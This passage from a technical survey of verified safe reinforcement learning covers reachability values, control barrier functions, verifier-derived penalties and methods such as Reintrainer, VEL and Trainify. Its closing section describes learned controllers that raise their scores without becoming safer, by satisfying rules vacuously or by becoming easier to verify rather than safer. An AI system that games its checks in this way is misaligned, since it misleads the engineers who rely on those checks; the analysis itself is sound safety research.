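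*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea with a yes-or-no reward. The agent receives βᵏ, where β is a discount factor, if it first arrives safely in a known base set after k steps, and nothing otherwise. For a given policy, discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value. But when β = 0.9, a safe arrival after 100 steps is worth 0.00003, which a neural network can't reliably distinguish from zero.

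Hsu and colleagues measured how often their learned values were wrong by running the trained policy from many states and comparing each outcome with the sign of the network's prediction. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails.

| Simulated task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Steering a car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
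| Lunar Lander | 20% | 4% |
| One car attacks a target, another defends it | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The theorem rules out false successes for the exact solution of the equation. The networks only approximated that solution, and in the two harder tasks their false-success rate was 20% or more.

They also compared their method with ordinary learning from a sum of costs, in a task where a particle drifts steadily upwards and the agent steers it sideways past obstacles. The ordinary learner did reasonably well only with a suitable penalty for collisions, and its paths often passed close to the obstacles. When they replaced the obstacles with two thin ones, it failed to steer around them from the region directly below. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary learner used γ = 0.95 and the new method used 0.9999. With γ = 0.95, the penalty for a collision 50 steps away is discounted to 8%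 of its full value, so the shorter horizon may explain part of the difference.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers often guarantee safety with a control barrier function instead of a reachability value. This is a function h of the state that is zero on the boundary of a chosen safe set, positive inside it and negative outside. In every state of the set, some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

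where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A controller that always picks an action satisfying this condition therefore never leaves the set. The standard definition also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary.

For the stop-line car, h = d − v²/10 is a control barrier function because full braking keeps it constant. The distance d alone is not, because the condition doesn't allow d to decrease further once the car reaches the line (d = 0), and no braking can stop a moving car instantly.

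For this car, the look-ahead margin is therefore a control barrier function, but the two methods restrict the driver differently. A car 30 metres from the line at 15 m/s has h = 7.5, and with α(h) = h the barrier condition requires it to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The look-ahead margin lets it coast for another half second if it then brakes fully.

A reachability calculation generally finds the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe. An engineer can choose a simpler control barrier function that covers a smaller set, but must still show that a suitable action exists in every state in that set. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both as examples of a "feasibility function", which replaces an endless series of future constraints with a single condition on the present state.

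### Safety as a constraint on learning

Maximising the look-ahead margin everywhere makes a car brake even when it is 500 metres from the line. Yu and colleagues instead maximise the task reward and require only that the margin doesn't become negative. They also measure it for the current policy instead of the safest one:

V^π(s) = min{g(s), V^π(s′)}, where s′ is the state the policy π leads to.

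If the policy coasts for too long, V^π is negative even at a distance where braking would still prevent the violation. The constraint then pushes the policy to brake earlier. The constraint already holds far from the line, so the agent can pursue its task there.

The constraint applies separately to each starting state, so Yu and colleagues replace the single weight λ of the Lagrangian method with a network that calculates a weight for each state. They cap this weight at a large number because it would otherwise grow without limit in states where no policy can avoid a violation. The task reward then hardly matters in those states, and the agent learns to keep the violation as small as possible. With a single weight, these states would make the agent more cautious everywhere.

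During training, the value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the weights slowest. Yu and colleagues prove that this process converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions, as well as other assumptions that they acknowledge may be too strict in practice. They also train with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, so their method has the same optimistic error.

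The first experiment used a double integrator, for which a grid method can calculate the correct set of safe states. The learned set closely matched it, while a controller based on a control barrier function produced a smaller set.

The second task was a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane. It had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, and the circle extended beyond those limits. The results are averages over five training runs:

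| Method | Altitude violations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability constraint | none by the end of training | followed the circle closely within the limits |
| Control barrier function | none | flew only horizontally |
| Safety index | yes | flew above the upper limit |
| Lagrangian limit on total cost | yes | earned a higher return by leaving the permitted band |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | yes | earned a higher return by leaving the permitted band |

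The safety index is another hand-designed function that must fall whenever it is positive. Both functions depended on settings the engineer chose. The barrier condition used the altitude limits and vertical speed but not how quickly the drone could stop climbing, much like using d instead of d − v²/10 for the car. A barrier function based on stopping distance might have permitted vertical flight, so the result is stronger evidence about this barrier function than about barrier functions in general.

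The third set of tasks came from Safety Gym, where simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, using up to 112 sensor readings. Training with the look-ahead margin gave the lowest violation rate of the methods tested. Its return was comparable to or better than that of the two methods with hand-designed functions, whose constraint values hovered around the limit.

These results concern trained agents. Early in training, the reachability method caused more violations because it explored up to the boundary of the safe set. Yu and colleagues call this a limitation for learning on real machines. Ganai and colleagues describe an alternative by Chen and colleagues, who trained a racing agent with two policies, one that drives for speed and one that takes over when the learned value indicates danger.

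### Disturbances and chance

All these equations assume that each action leads to exactly one next state. If the road, the wind or another driver can change the outcome, the designer has to decide how to treat the possible next states.

The strictest approach assumes the worst possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a game in which the agent acts to raise the lowest margin and a disturbance acts to reduce it. If a car's brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the agent must plan for 4, so it needs 28.1 metres to stop from 15 m/s instead of the 22.5 it would need at 5. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can make an agent excessively cautious.

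The average margin over possible outcomes is easier to learn but can hide a rare, severe violation. If an action leads to a worst margin of +2 in 99% of cases and −10 in the rest, the average is +1.88, which looks safe. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this by learning the probability that the policy will ever violate the constraint, which is 1% here. This probability doesn't measure how serious a violation would be, so for states where violations are unavoidable, the method also minimises a discounted sum of costs, which grows with the size and number of violations.

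*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks where the agent must reach a goal safely with at least a given probability and at the lowest cost. Its value function is a lower bound on the probability of success. If the exact value is 0.95, the agent succeeds in at least 95% of runs. But training only estimates this value, and an estimate that is too high is not a lower bound.

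### Larger systems and a more accurate equation

The largest systems have grown from 18 state variables in Fisac and colleagues' work to 112 sensor readings in Yu and colleagues'. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because many sensor readings can describe the same few obstacles. Grid methods can't calculate the correct values for systems this large, so researchers have to judge the learned values by how the agents behave.

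Three papers from 2026 extend the method to more demanding machines. *λ-Reachability* applies it to humanoid robots, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies it to cars that must avoid an imminent crash. *CrossSafe* aims for a safety filter that works on robots with different bodies. Such a filter calculates the look-ahead margin from a network's learned, compressed description of the scene. If this description omits an obstacle, the margin can't account for it.

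Other research examines the equation itself. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that Fisac and colleagues' method scales to larger systems but criticises its discounting as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that earlier methods either changed which states count as reachable or lacked a matching update rule for learning. It proposes a discounted update whose zero boundary agrees with the original definition, and reports close agreement with conventional solutions in numerical experiments. This update would remove the band of distances at which a doomed car appears safe, but a neural network would still make errors when approximating the solution.

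### From an estimate to a proof

Those network errors are the main objection to learned safety values. The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the values are stored in a table and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Hsu and colleagues say the proofs don't extend to neural networks. A network can be accurate on average but wrong in a rare state, which may be where the agent most needs the value.

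Hsu and colleagues respond by treating the trained policy as an "untrusted oracle". Before the car takes a proposed action, a computer simulates that action followed by the learned policy. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the car may take the action. Otherwise, it follows the learned policy, which an earlier simulation has shown to succeed from the current state. In the steering tasks, this reduced false successes to zero by construction, provided the simulator is accurate. A poor learned policy only makes the check reject more actions.

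The check is weaker when another agent can interfere, since one simulation covers only one way that agent might behave. In the attack-defence game, Hsu and colleagues took 500 states from which the attacker won against the learned defender, then tried up to 59,049 sequences of moves for the defender. In 33% of these states, at least one of the sequences stopped the attacker.

A verifier can instead examine the learned function, W, over a whole region. It has to prove that in every state where W is zero or more, the present margin is not negative and some available action leads to another state where W is zero or more. Together these conditions imply that an agent starting in any of these states can stay safe forever. The proof doesn't require W to be the correct look-ahead margin. For the stop-line car, W = d − v²/8 is too cautious but passes, because full braking keeps it from falling. W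 = d − v²/12 is too optimistic and fails. At 18.8 metres and 15 m/s it is slightly positive, but after a tenth of a second of full braking it is about −0.2, so the verifier can return the original state as a counterexample.

Such a proof needs a model of the dynamics and has to cover every state in the region, so it involves some of the same growth in computation that made grids impractical. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, accept a weaker guarantee. They record states in which the agent acts unsafely during training, then search the surrounding regions for other inputs that produce unsafe actions from the trained network. A control barrier function keeps the robot away from these regions and from obstacles by adjusting the speeds the policy outputs. Marzari, Trotti and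 colleagues report no violations when they deployed the method on a wheeled robot and a water-monitoring boat. But the search identifies unsafe regions with high confidence rather than certainty, and it covers only the regions around failures that occurred in training.

One can also bound the error of the learned value with a standard result for contractions, cited by Akametalu and colleagues. If one more update would change no state's value by more than r, the estimate is within r/(1 − γ) of the equation's solution. An engineer could then accept only states whose value exceeds this bound plus the error from discounting.

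Raising γ reduces the discounting error but increases the network's error. Suppose r is 1 millimetre for the car at 15 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the network's error is at most 0.1 metres and the discounting error is 2.2 metres. With γ = 0.999, they are at most 1 metre and 0.23 metres respectively, so the higher γ gives a smaller total. If r is 1 centimetre, the lower γ is better, because the total is about 3.2 metres for γ = 0.99 and 10.2 metres for γ = 0.999. r must be the largest change in any state. The average error that a training program usually reports can be far smaller and doesn't bound the error in the worst state.

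## Margins a verifier computes for the policy itself

The margins in the earlier sections describe one action, one run or one state. A verifier can also compute a policy-level margin, a single number for a policy over a whole region of states. This margin covers states the agent has never visited, which a log of past runs cannot. But a learning algorithm rewards individual actions, so using the margin as a reward requires deciding which actions it should count for or against.

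### Four numbers for one small policy

Suppose a tiny network controls the brakes of the stop-line car. It calculates x = v − d/4 from the speed v and the distance d to the line, and feeds x to two units. The first outputs x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise. The second does the same with x − 5. The braking rate, in m/s², is the first unit's output minus the second's. The car therefore brakes at a rate of x, but never below 0 or above 5.

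The engineer wants the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more whenever it is 20 to 28 metres from the line and travelling at 10 to 12 m/s. Braking at that rate stops a car from 12 m/s within 18 metres. A verifier can compute at least four different numbers for this policy:

| Number | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bound | The lowest margin that the verifier cannot rule out | −3 for the whole region, −1 after splitting it |
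| Violating fraction | The share of the region in which the policy breaks the rule | 12.5% |
| Strictest rule that holds | The highest braking rate that the policy always reaches | 3 m/s², which is 1 short |
| Worst-case abstract violation | How far past the line the car might get, by a conservative calculation | 8.5 metres after three seconds |

The guaranteed bound comes from interval bounds. The verifier replaces each quantity with a range and pushes the ranges through the network:

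1. d/4 lies between 5 and 7, so x lies between 10 − 7 = 3 and 12 − 5 = 7.
2. The x unit therefore outputs between 3 and 7. The other unit receives between −2 and 2, so it outputs between 0 and 2.
3. The braking rate is at least 3 − 2 = 1 and at most 7 − 0 = 7.

The rule requires 4, so the margin is at least 1 − 4 = −3. This bound is sound but loose, because it combines an output of 3 from one unit, which occurs only at x = 3, with an output of 2 from the other, which occurs only at x = 7. Interval bounds don't account for such dependencies, and they usually get looser with every layer of a network.

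Splitting the region tightens the bound. If the verifier treats distances of 20 to 24 and 24 to 28 metres separately, the lowest braking rate it finds rises from 1 to 2 m/s². If it also splits the speeds at 11 m/s, the lowest rate rises to 3 and the margin to −1. Further splitting can't improve on this, because the car actually brakes at only 3 m/s² when it is 28 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s, so that state is a counterexample.

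The verifier can also split on whether a unit is on or off. If x is above 5, both units are on and the braking rate is exactly 5. Otherwise, the x − 5 unit is off and the rate is x, which is at least 3. These two cases give the exact answer. According to Marzari and colleagues, modern verifiers combine both kinds of splitting with linear bounds, which keep some of the connections that interval bounds discard. In their benchmarks, such tools handled a growing number of checks better than exact solvers did.

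The violating fraction measures how much of the region the policy fails in, rather than how badly it fails at the worst point. The policy brakes too gently when v is below d/4 + 4. This happens only in the corner where the car is slow and far away, a triangle that covers one eighth of the region.

The verifier finds the strictest rule that holds by weakening the original rule until it becomes true. The policy brakes at 3 m/s² or more everywhere in the region, which agrees with the exact worst margin of −1. The engineer could instead keep the requirement at 4 m/s² and limit the rule to speeds of 11 m/s and above, where the policy always meets it. The result therefore depends on which part of the rule the engineer allows to vary.

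These three numbers concern single decisions. The worst-case abstract violation concerns the closed loop of policy and car. Suppose the network sets the brakes once a second. At a braking rate of b, the car travels v − b/2 metres in the next second and loses b m/s. The verifier calculates a box that is certain to contain every possible state after each second:

| Time | Distance to the line | Speed | Braking rate |
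|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 to 28 m | 10 to 12 m/s | 3 to 5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 9.5 to 20.5 m | 5 to 9 m/s | 0 to 5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0.5 to 18 m | 0 to 9 m/s | 0 to 5 m/s² |
| 3 s | −8.5 to 20.5 m | | |

No car that starts in the region ever crosses the line under this policy, although the last box includes a position 8.5 metres past it. The box at two seconds includes a car half a metre from the line at 9 m/s, a state no real run reaches. The policy breaks the braking rule in an eighth of the starting states but is still safe from them, because the rule requires harder braking than necessary. At 28 metres from the line and 10 m/s, braking at 1.8 m/s² would be enough.

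### The violating fraction as a penalty

If an engineer used the guaranteed bound, −1, as the reward for every action in a batch of training runs, braking and coasting would receive the same reward. When runs have equal length, a constant reward gives the agent no incentive to choose one action over the other.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) limit the reward to the states where it is relevant. They trained a small wheeled robot to navigate without a map, using 11 laser distance readings and the direction and distance of its goal. One rule forbids driving forward when the laser shows an obstacle close in front, regardless of the other readings and the goal's position. Two more rules forbid turning towards an obstacle on the left or right.

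When the robot is in a state that one of these rules covers, the program draws random states from the rule's region and runs the policy network on each. The fraction of these states in which the network picks the forbidden action becomes a penalty. If the robot has an accident that none of the rules covers, the program adds a rule against taking the same action in similar states.

The usual alternative is a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which gives no information about nearby states until the robot has had accidents there too. By contrast, the violating fraction can be as high as 80% before the robot has tried most of those states.

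Sampling makes this fast enough for training. Marchesini and colleagues tested the estimates on ten networks saved at random points during training:

| Method | Average violating fraction | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier (ProVe) | 76.53% | 157 s |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

A thousand checks would take almost two days with the verifier and about a minute with 10,000 samples each. The small errors are averages for networks that broke the rules most of the time, and rare violations are easier to miss. If the forbidden action occurs in 0.1% of the region, 100 samples miss it about 90% of the time. Since 10,000 samples take hardly any longer, there is little reason to use only 100.

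*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this work, gives the estimate a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee puts an upper limit on the size of the violating area but can't show that the area is empty. For example, if 10,000 random samples contain no violation, the violating fraction is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

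The penalty still doesn't show which action was at fault. The braking policy, for example, has a violating fraction of 12.5%. At 20 metres and 12 m/s, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and obeys the rule. At 28 metres and 10 m/s, it brakes at 3 m/s² and breaks the rule. The penalty is 0.125 in both cases because it depends on the state and the policy, not on the action the car has just taken.

The agent can learn from this penalty which actions lead into the region or keep it there. This is often the right lesson for the robot, because driving towards an obstacle keeps it in the region, where it receives the penalty again, while turning away ends the penalties.

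The penalty also falls if the policy improves within the region. Standard learning algorithms don't exploit this, because they treat the reward for a given state and action as fixed by the environment. An engineer could instead train the network directly to lower the average probability of the forbidden action over the sampled states. This average changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can lower it without using a reward. Marchesini and colleagues did not test this variant.

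They compared four ways of training in worlds where the robot could drive through obstacles at a cost, which makes unsafe shortcuts tempting. These are the results in a larger, unfamiliar world, averaged over the best policies from ten training runs:

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
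| Penalty by violating fraction | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Lagrangian limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

Using the violating fraction instead of a plain collision penalty cut the collision cost by 30% and let the robot reach more goals. With the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training, the collision cost was almost the same, but the robot reached only a third as many goals.

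A formal verifier then measured the violating fractions of policies trained in two of these worlds. Added up over the three rules, the fractions were 8% lower with the new penalty than with the collision penalty when the obstacles stood still, and 30% lower when they moved. For individual rules, though, results often varied more between training runs than between methods. The Lagrangian policies were also less likely to drive forward at an obstacle in both worlds. No method brought the average violating fraction of any rule to zero, so the penalty did not produce a policy that a verifier could certify.

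Marchesini and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated drone, for which they found rules hard to write by hand. They used only the rules that the program adds after accidents, and the new penalty still gave the best balance of reward and cost over ten runs. So the method doesn't require detailed knowledge of the task, but without hand-written rules, the drone must have accidents before there is anything to sample.

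### Searching for the strictest rule that holds

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, present a method called Reintrainer that continues until it has a proof. It repeats three stages:

1. The agent trains for several rounds, with penalties for breaking the rules.
2. A verifier checks the rules. If it proves them all and the agent's performance has settled, training stops.
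3. Otherwise, the program measures how far the policy is from satisfying each rule and recalculates the penalties.

To measure that distance, the program uses binary search to find the point where the verifier's result changes. For the braking policy, "at least 4 m/s²" fails and "at least 0" holds. The program tries 2 and then 3, which both hold, then 3.5, which fails, and keeps narrowing the range toward 3. Six checks after the first two locate the value to within 0.1. Halving the range works because every rule implies all the weaker ones, so the result changes only once. The gap is the distance from 4 to 3. Because each check takes time, the program measures the gap for only one quantity in each rule.

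The gap describes the whole policy, but the agent receives a penalty only when it breaks a rule. The size of the penalty depends on how deep inside the rule's region the violation happens. In the Mountain Car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb a hill. The rule forbids accelerating left when the car's position is between −0.60 and −0.40 and it is moving right at a speed between 0.03 and 0.07.

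Suppose the car breaks this rule at a speed of 0.05. If position and speed count equally, the penalty is proportional to 0.56 at position −0.50, in the middle of the region, and to 0.25 at −0.41, near its edge. Yang and colleagues reason that the car near the edge needs only a small change to comply, since it would soon be outside the region. The penalty measures how far the car is from a state where the rule no longer applies, which may be only weakly related to danger.

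The full method weights each measurement by how strongly a small change in it affects the policy's output at the region's edge. It then multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on the gap. In one experiment, this factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.73 for a gap of 1 and falls to 0.5 as the gap shrinks to 0. The gap therefore scales all the penalties, while the individual violations determine which actions receive them.

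Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six small control tasks. B1 and B2 are systems that must reach a target region, and Tora is a cart on a spring that must stay within limits:

| Task | Reward, ordinary training → Reintrainer | Rule proved? | Training time (s) | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −103.8 → −101.9 | no → yes | 197 → 878 | 117 → 96 |
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | no → yes | 60 → 192 | 0 → 15 |
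| Pendulum | −142.9 → −132.9 | yes → yes | 150 → 809 | 68 → 400 |
| B1 | −122.0 → −119.1 | yes → yes | 80 → 84 | 160 → 256 |
| B2 | −20.9 → −20.8 | yes → yes | 54 → 140 | 64 → 128 |
| Tora (smaller network) | −50 → −50 | no → yes | 33 → 491 | 0 → 0 |

Reintrainer produced a provable policy in all six tasks, while ordinary training did so in three. A proof is a stronger result than a lower violation rate because it covers every state in the rule's region. Reintrainer took up to 15 times as long as ordinary training.

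During training, Reintrainer caused more violations than ordinary training in four of the six tasks. In CartPole, where violations were too rare to learn from, the program added some counterexamples to the training data. In Pendulum, Yang and colleagues consider the extra violations acceptable because they helped the final policy satisfy the rule. That reasoning applies in a simulator but not to a machine that learns by acting in the real world.

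The Reintrainer paper reports that Reintrainer earned significantly more reward than ordinary training in every task, but the two methods tied in CartPole and Tora. In Pendulum, scores varied so much between the 100 test runs that chance alone could explain a difference of 10 points.

### Whether the penalties preserve the best policy

Yang and colleagues claim, based on the theorem about potential-based shaping, that their penalties don't change which policy is best. If this were true, the penalties could never make an agent give up reward to obey a rule.

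Reintrainer uses the plain penalty for rules about a single decision, such as the one in Pendulum. This penalty applies only to violating actions, so it can change which policy is best. For example, if a run ends after one decision, and the forbidden action earns 1 and the permitted one 0.9, a penalty of 0.5 makes the permitted action the better choice. The published proof doesn't account for this because it covers only the case of a violation and then treats the penalty as a function of the state alone.

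For rules that span several steps, Reintrainer spreads the penalties over time. If Fₜ is the penalty at step t, written as a negative number, then for rules about avoiding an action the agent receives

F̃ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/λ + μF̃ₜ₊₁.

The proof drops the last term on the grounds that μ is usually small. Suppose μ is zero, λ equals the discount factor of 0.9, and the agent commits one violation with a penalty of 1. The agent receives −1 at that step and +1.11 at the next. Discounted by one step, the 1.11 is worth 1, so the two rewards cancel. The best policy stays the same because a violation doesn't lower the total discounted reward, unless it happens at the last step.

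Restoring the last term, which the proof drops, doesn't fix this. With μ = 0.3, a violation at the first step of a run brings −0.67 followed by +1.11, a discounted total of +0.33, so the agent would earn a small bonus for breaking the rule. The bonus soon becomes negligible for violations later in the run, but the term can still shift the best policy toward breaking the rule.

In most of these tasks, the agent can probably obey the rule without lowering its score, which may explain how the trained policies came to satisfy their rules. Both CartPole policies scored 500, the maximum, although only one satisfied the rule. That rule applies when the cart is near the left edge and moving right, with the pole leaning far to the right. A policy that balances well seldom gets into such a state, so what it would do there hardly affects its score. Many policies therefore tie for the best score, and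 some of them obey the rule.

In Mountain Car, the rule forbids pushing left when the car is already moving fast to the right, which a good driver would rarely do. Reward improved slightly, perhaps because the penalties helped the agent find a better policy than ordinary training had.

The Tora result is harder to explain. Neither agent committed any violation during training and both earned the same reward, yet the verifier proved the rule only for the Reintrainer policy. Penalties for observed violations can't explain this difference. The method can also reward an agent for satisfying a rule, which may explain it, but the difference may also be due to chance in training.

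None of the six tasks clearly tests whether the method can make an agent comply when complying lowers its reward. In such a task, the penalty would have to change which policy is best, and the engineer would again have to choose the penalty's weight.

### Adjusting the policy without a reward

Changing the policy's parameters directly avoids the question of credit. The braking policy multiplies the distance by a coefficient of 0.25, which gives a worst-case abstract violation of 8.5 metres after three seconds. Lowering the coefficient to 0.2 reduces the violation to 3.65 metres, because the car brakes harder from further away, and raising it to 0.3 increases the violation to 12 metres. Trying both values shows that the coefficient should be lowered, without judging any individual action.

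*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022) applies this idea in Marvel, a system that reduces the amount of violation in a conservative model of the closed loop. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, describe a very similar system, VEL, in detail. VEL's controllers are short programs of the form "if this condition holds, use this linear formula, otherwise use that one".

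VEL first trains such a program by reinforcement learning. A verifier then calculates a conservative set of states for each time step, including the moments between control decisions. The violation of a limit is the largest amount by which any state in the set exceeds it, or zero if none does. VEL combines the violations by the rules of the quantitative semantics with the signs reversed, but ignores the margin by which a limit is met. A combined violation of zero proves that the modelled system satisfies the property.

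The verifier can't supply a gradient, so VEL estimates one by random search. It shifts all the program's parameters slightly in a random direction ω, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and verifies both versions. Over N random directions, the estimate is the average of

[L(θ + νω) − L(θ − νω)]/ν · ω,

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the worst-case violation and ν for the size of the shift. VEL moves the parameters against this estimate and repeats until the violation is zero. With ten directions, each update takes 20 verifications.

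This is practical only if verification is fast. Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 control problems. Verifying the final program took less than 10 seconds for 12 of them and 233 seconds for the slowest, Mountain Car. For adaptive cruise control it took 5.6 seconds, so 20 checks would take about two minutes. Verisig, a verifier for neural controllers, took 1,512 seconds for a small network on the same problem, so 20 checks would take more than eight hours. Wang and Zhu say they don't mean to rank the tools, since the controllers differ, but the difference in time shows why they chose short programs.

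Seven of the 14 programs passed verification straight after reinforcement learning. The other seven had performed well in simulation but failed because the verifier's sets had grown too large, as the boxes did for the stop-line car. VEL repaired all seven, each in a total of 2 to 196 seconds. Wang and Zhu plot the progress for six cases, averaged over five random seeds, and the violation fell to zero in all six.

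These repairs may not have made any controller safer, because the violation includes the verifier's own approximation errors. VEL can lower the violation by finding a program that behaves better or one that is only easier to analyse. The updates also ignore the task reward, so they preserve what the specification demands, such as reaching a target, but can worsen fuel consumption or comfort. Like any check of the closed loop, VEL needs a model of the system.

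### Learning from counterexamples alone

A counterexample can guide training without any margin. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. A program calculates which boxes can be reached from each box and checks the resulting map for violations. If it finds any, it splits the boxes where they occur, and training resumes on the finer map with the reward unchanged.

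Splitting a box lets the policy act differently in its two parts when one action could not suit both. For example, if Mountain Car fails a property in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2, Trainify splits the box at 0.1. But the reward gives the agent no guidance on which action to choose in either half. Yang and colleagues attribute Trainify's failures in their tests to this lack of guidance.

Trainify's verifier only looks up one action for each box, so it never has to analyse the inside of the network. In Mountain Car, it took 26.8 seconds to check that the car always reaches the hilltop for a network with 16 units in each of its two layers, and 29.1 seconds for one with 200. Verisig took 45.5 and 3,709 seconds for ordinary networks of the same sizes. The time Trainify's checks take depends on the number of boxes instead, and one property in CartPole took almost an hour.

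Jin and colleagues report that policies trained with Trainify satisfied every property in all 16 of their checks. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, policies trained with Trainify failed in Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora. The two papers checked different properties for Mountain Car and CartPole, so those results don't conflict. For Tora, both papers require the cart to stay within the same limits and use networks of the same sizes, but their results conflict. The two groups trained their policies separately, and neither paper explains the difference. This makes it hard to say how much better Reintrainer is than Trainify.

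An experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of a graded penalty. They trained agents on Pendulum with a fixed penalty of 2 for each violation, which they compare to learning from counterexamples alone, and then added the parts of their method one at a time. The scores are averages over 20 training runs:

| Penalty for a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | −146.5 |
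| Fixed | −153.7 |
| Distance to the edge of the rule's region | −152.9 |
| The same, scaled and combined across measurements | −148.6 |
| Also weighted by the policy's sensitivity | −151.9 |
| Also scaled by the gap | −144.8 |

The full method beat the fixed penalty by about 9 points, which is more than chance would normally produce. Its lead of less than 2 points over training without any penalty could easily be chance. Weighting by sensitivity made the result worse, perhaps because the program measured sensitivity on a network that had barely been trained.

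So in this task a graded penalty interfered less with the agent's performance than a fixed one. The experiment doesn't show whether the graded penalty also made the rule easier to satisfy, because Yang and colleagues compared only the rewards, and ordinary training had already produced a policy that satisfied the Pendulum rule. Repeating the comparison in Mountain Car or CartPole and counting the runs that end in a proof would show whether it does.

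## How a policy can raise its score without becoming safer

The methods described so far all pay an agent for a number that should rise as the agent becomes safer. This works only if four things are true:

1. The specification captures the harm that the engineer wants to prevent.
2. Partial credit rises only as the policy gets closer to satisfying the specification.
3. The policy cannot satisfy the checker by irrelevant means.
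4. The policy with the highest score is safe.

Each of these can fail.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

Suppose a delivery vehicle must obey the rule "if an obstacle is within 5 metres, keep speed below 2 m/s". Its margin is max(distance − 5, 2 − v):

| Situation | distance − 5 | 2 − v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| 50 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s | 45 | −13 | 45 |
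| Passing 8 m from it at 15 m/s | 3 | −13 | 3 |
| Passing 3 m from it at 1 m/s | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Touching it at 1 m/s | −5 | 1 | 1 |

At 50 metres, the margin is 45 at any speed. Within 5 metres, it can't exceed 2, which the vehicle reaches by standing still. The agent is therefore rewarded for staying away from obstacles rather than for slowing down near them.

Staying away may be safe until a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle. The vehicle then needs to slow down, which it has hardly practised, and its record of satisfying the rule doesn't show whether it will. Capping the margin at zero, as Qian and Mitsch did, removes the bonus for distance but doesn't make the vehicle practise slowing down.

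The last row shows a simpler problem. The rule limits speed near an obstacle but doesn't forbid hitting it, so a vehicle that drives into someone at 1 m/s has a positive margin. A proof would not reveal the omission, so the engineer has to notice it and add a requirement to keep some distance.

When part of a formula plays no role in a policy's success, researchers call the success vacuous. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a test for this in learned policies. In one example, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without entering a hole. If it visits a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one that visits "act" and then "reset" and one that avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same return.

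The test rewrites the formula as if "reset" were impossible, which turns the last requirement into "never visit act". The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the rewritten formula, so the reset requirement played no role there. The other path fails the rewritten formula, so it relied on the reset. Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which the tested part of the formula played no role.

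For the vehicle, the rewritten rule is "never come within 5 metres of an obstacle". If 98 of 100 successful runs satisfy it, the vacuity score is 98%, and only the other two provide evidence that the vehicle slows down when it should.

A high vacuity score can come from the environment rather than from training. If a fence keeps the vehicle away from every obstacle, no policy can score below 100%. Bacchiani therefore also calculates the lowest vacuity score that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. In the grid, a path through "act" exists, so the environment doesn't force the agent to avoid "act". These calculations are exact but require finite sets of states and actions.

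Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to weaken a requirement, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes. A policy that avoids "act" earns a perfect score with or without the reset requirement, so both training runs could end with the same policy, or with different ones only because the learner broke a tie differently. Bacchiani also reports related problems in a collection of 173 published specifications.

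A policy can satisfy some formulas trivially because of how they are written. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) adapted a specification language that had an operator for "up to n repetitions". It replaced that operator with one that requires a fixed number of repetitions, because the original was trivial to satisfy.

### Partial credit for programs that don't verify

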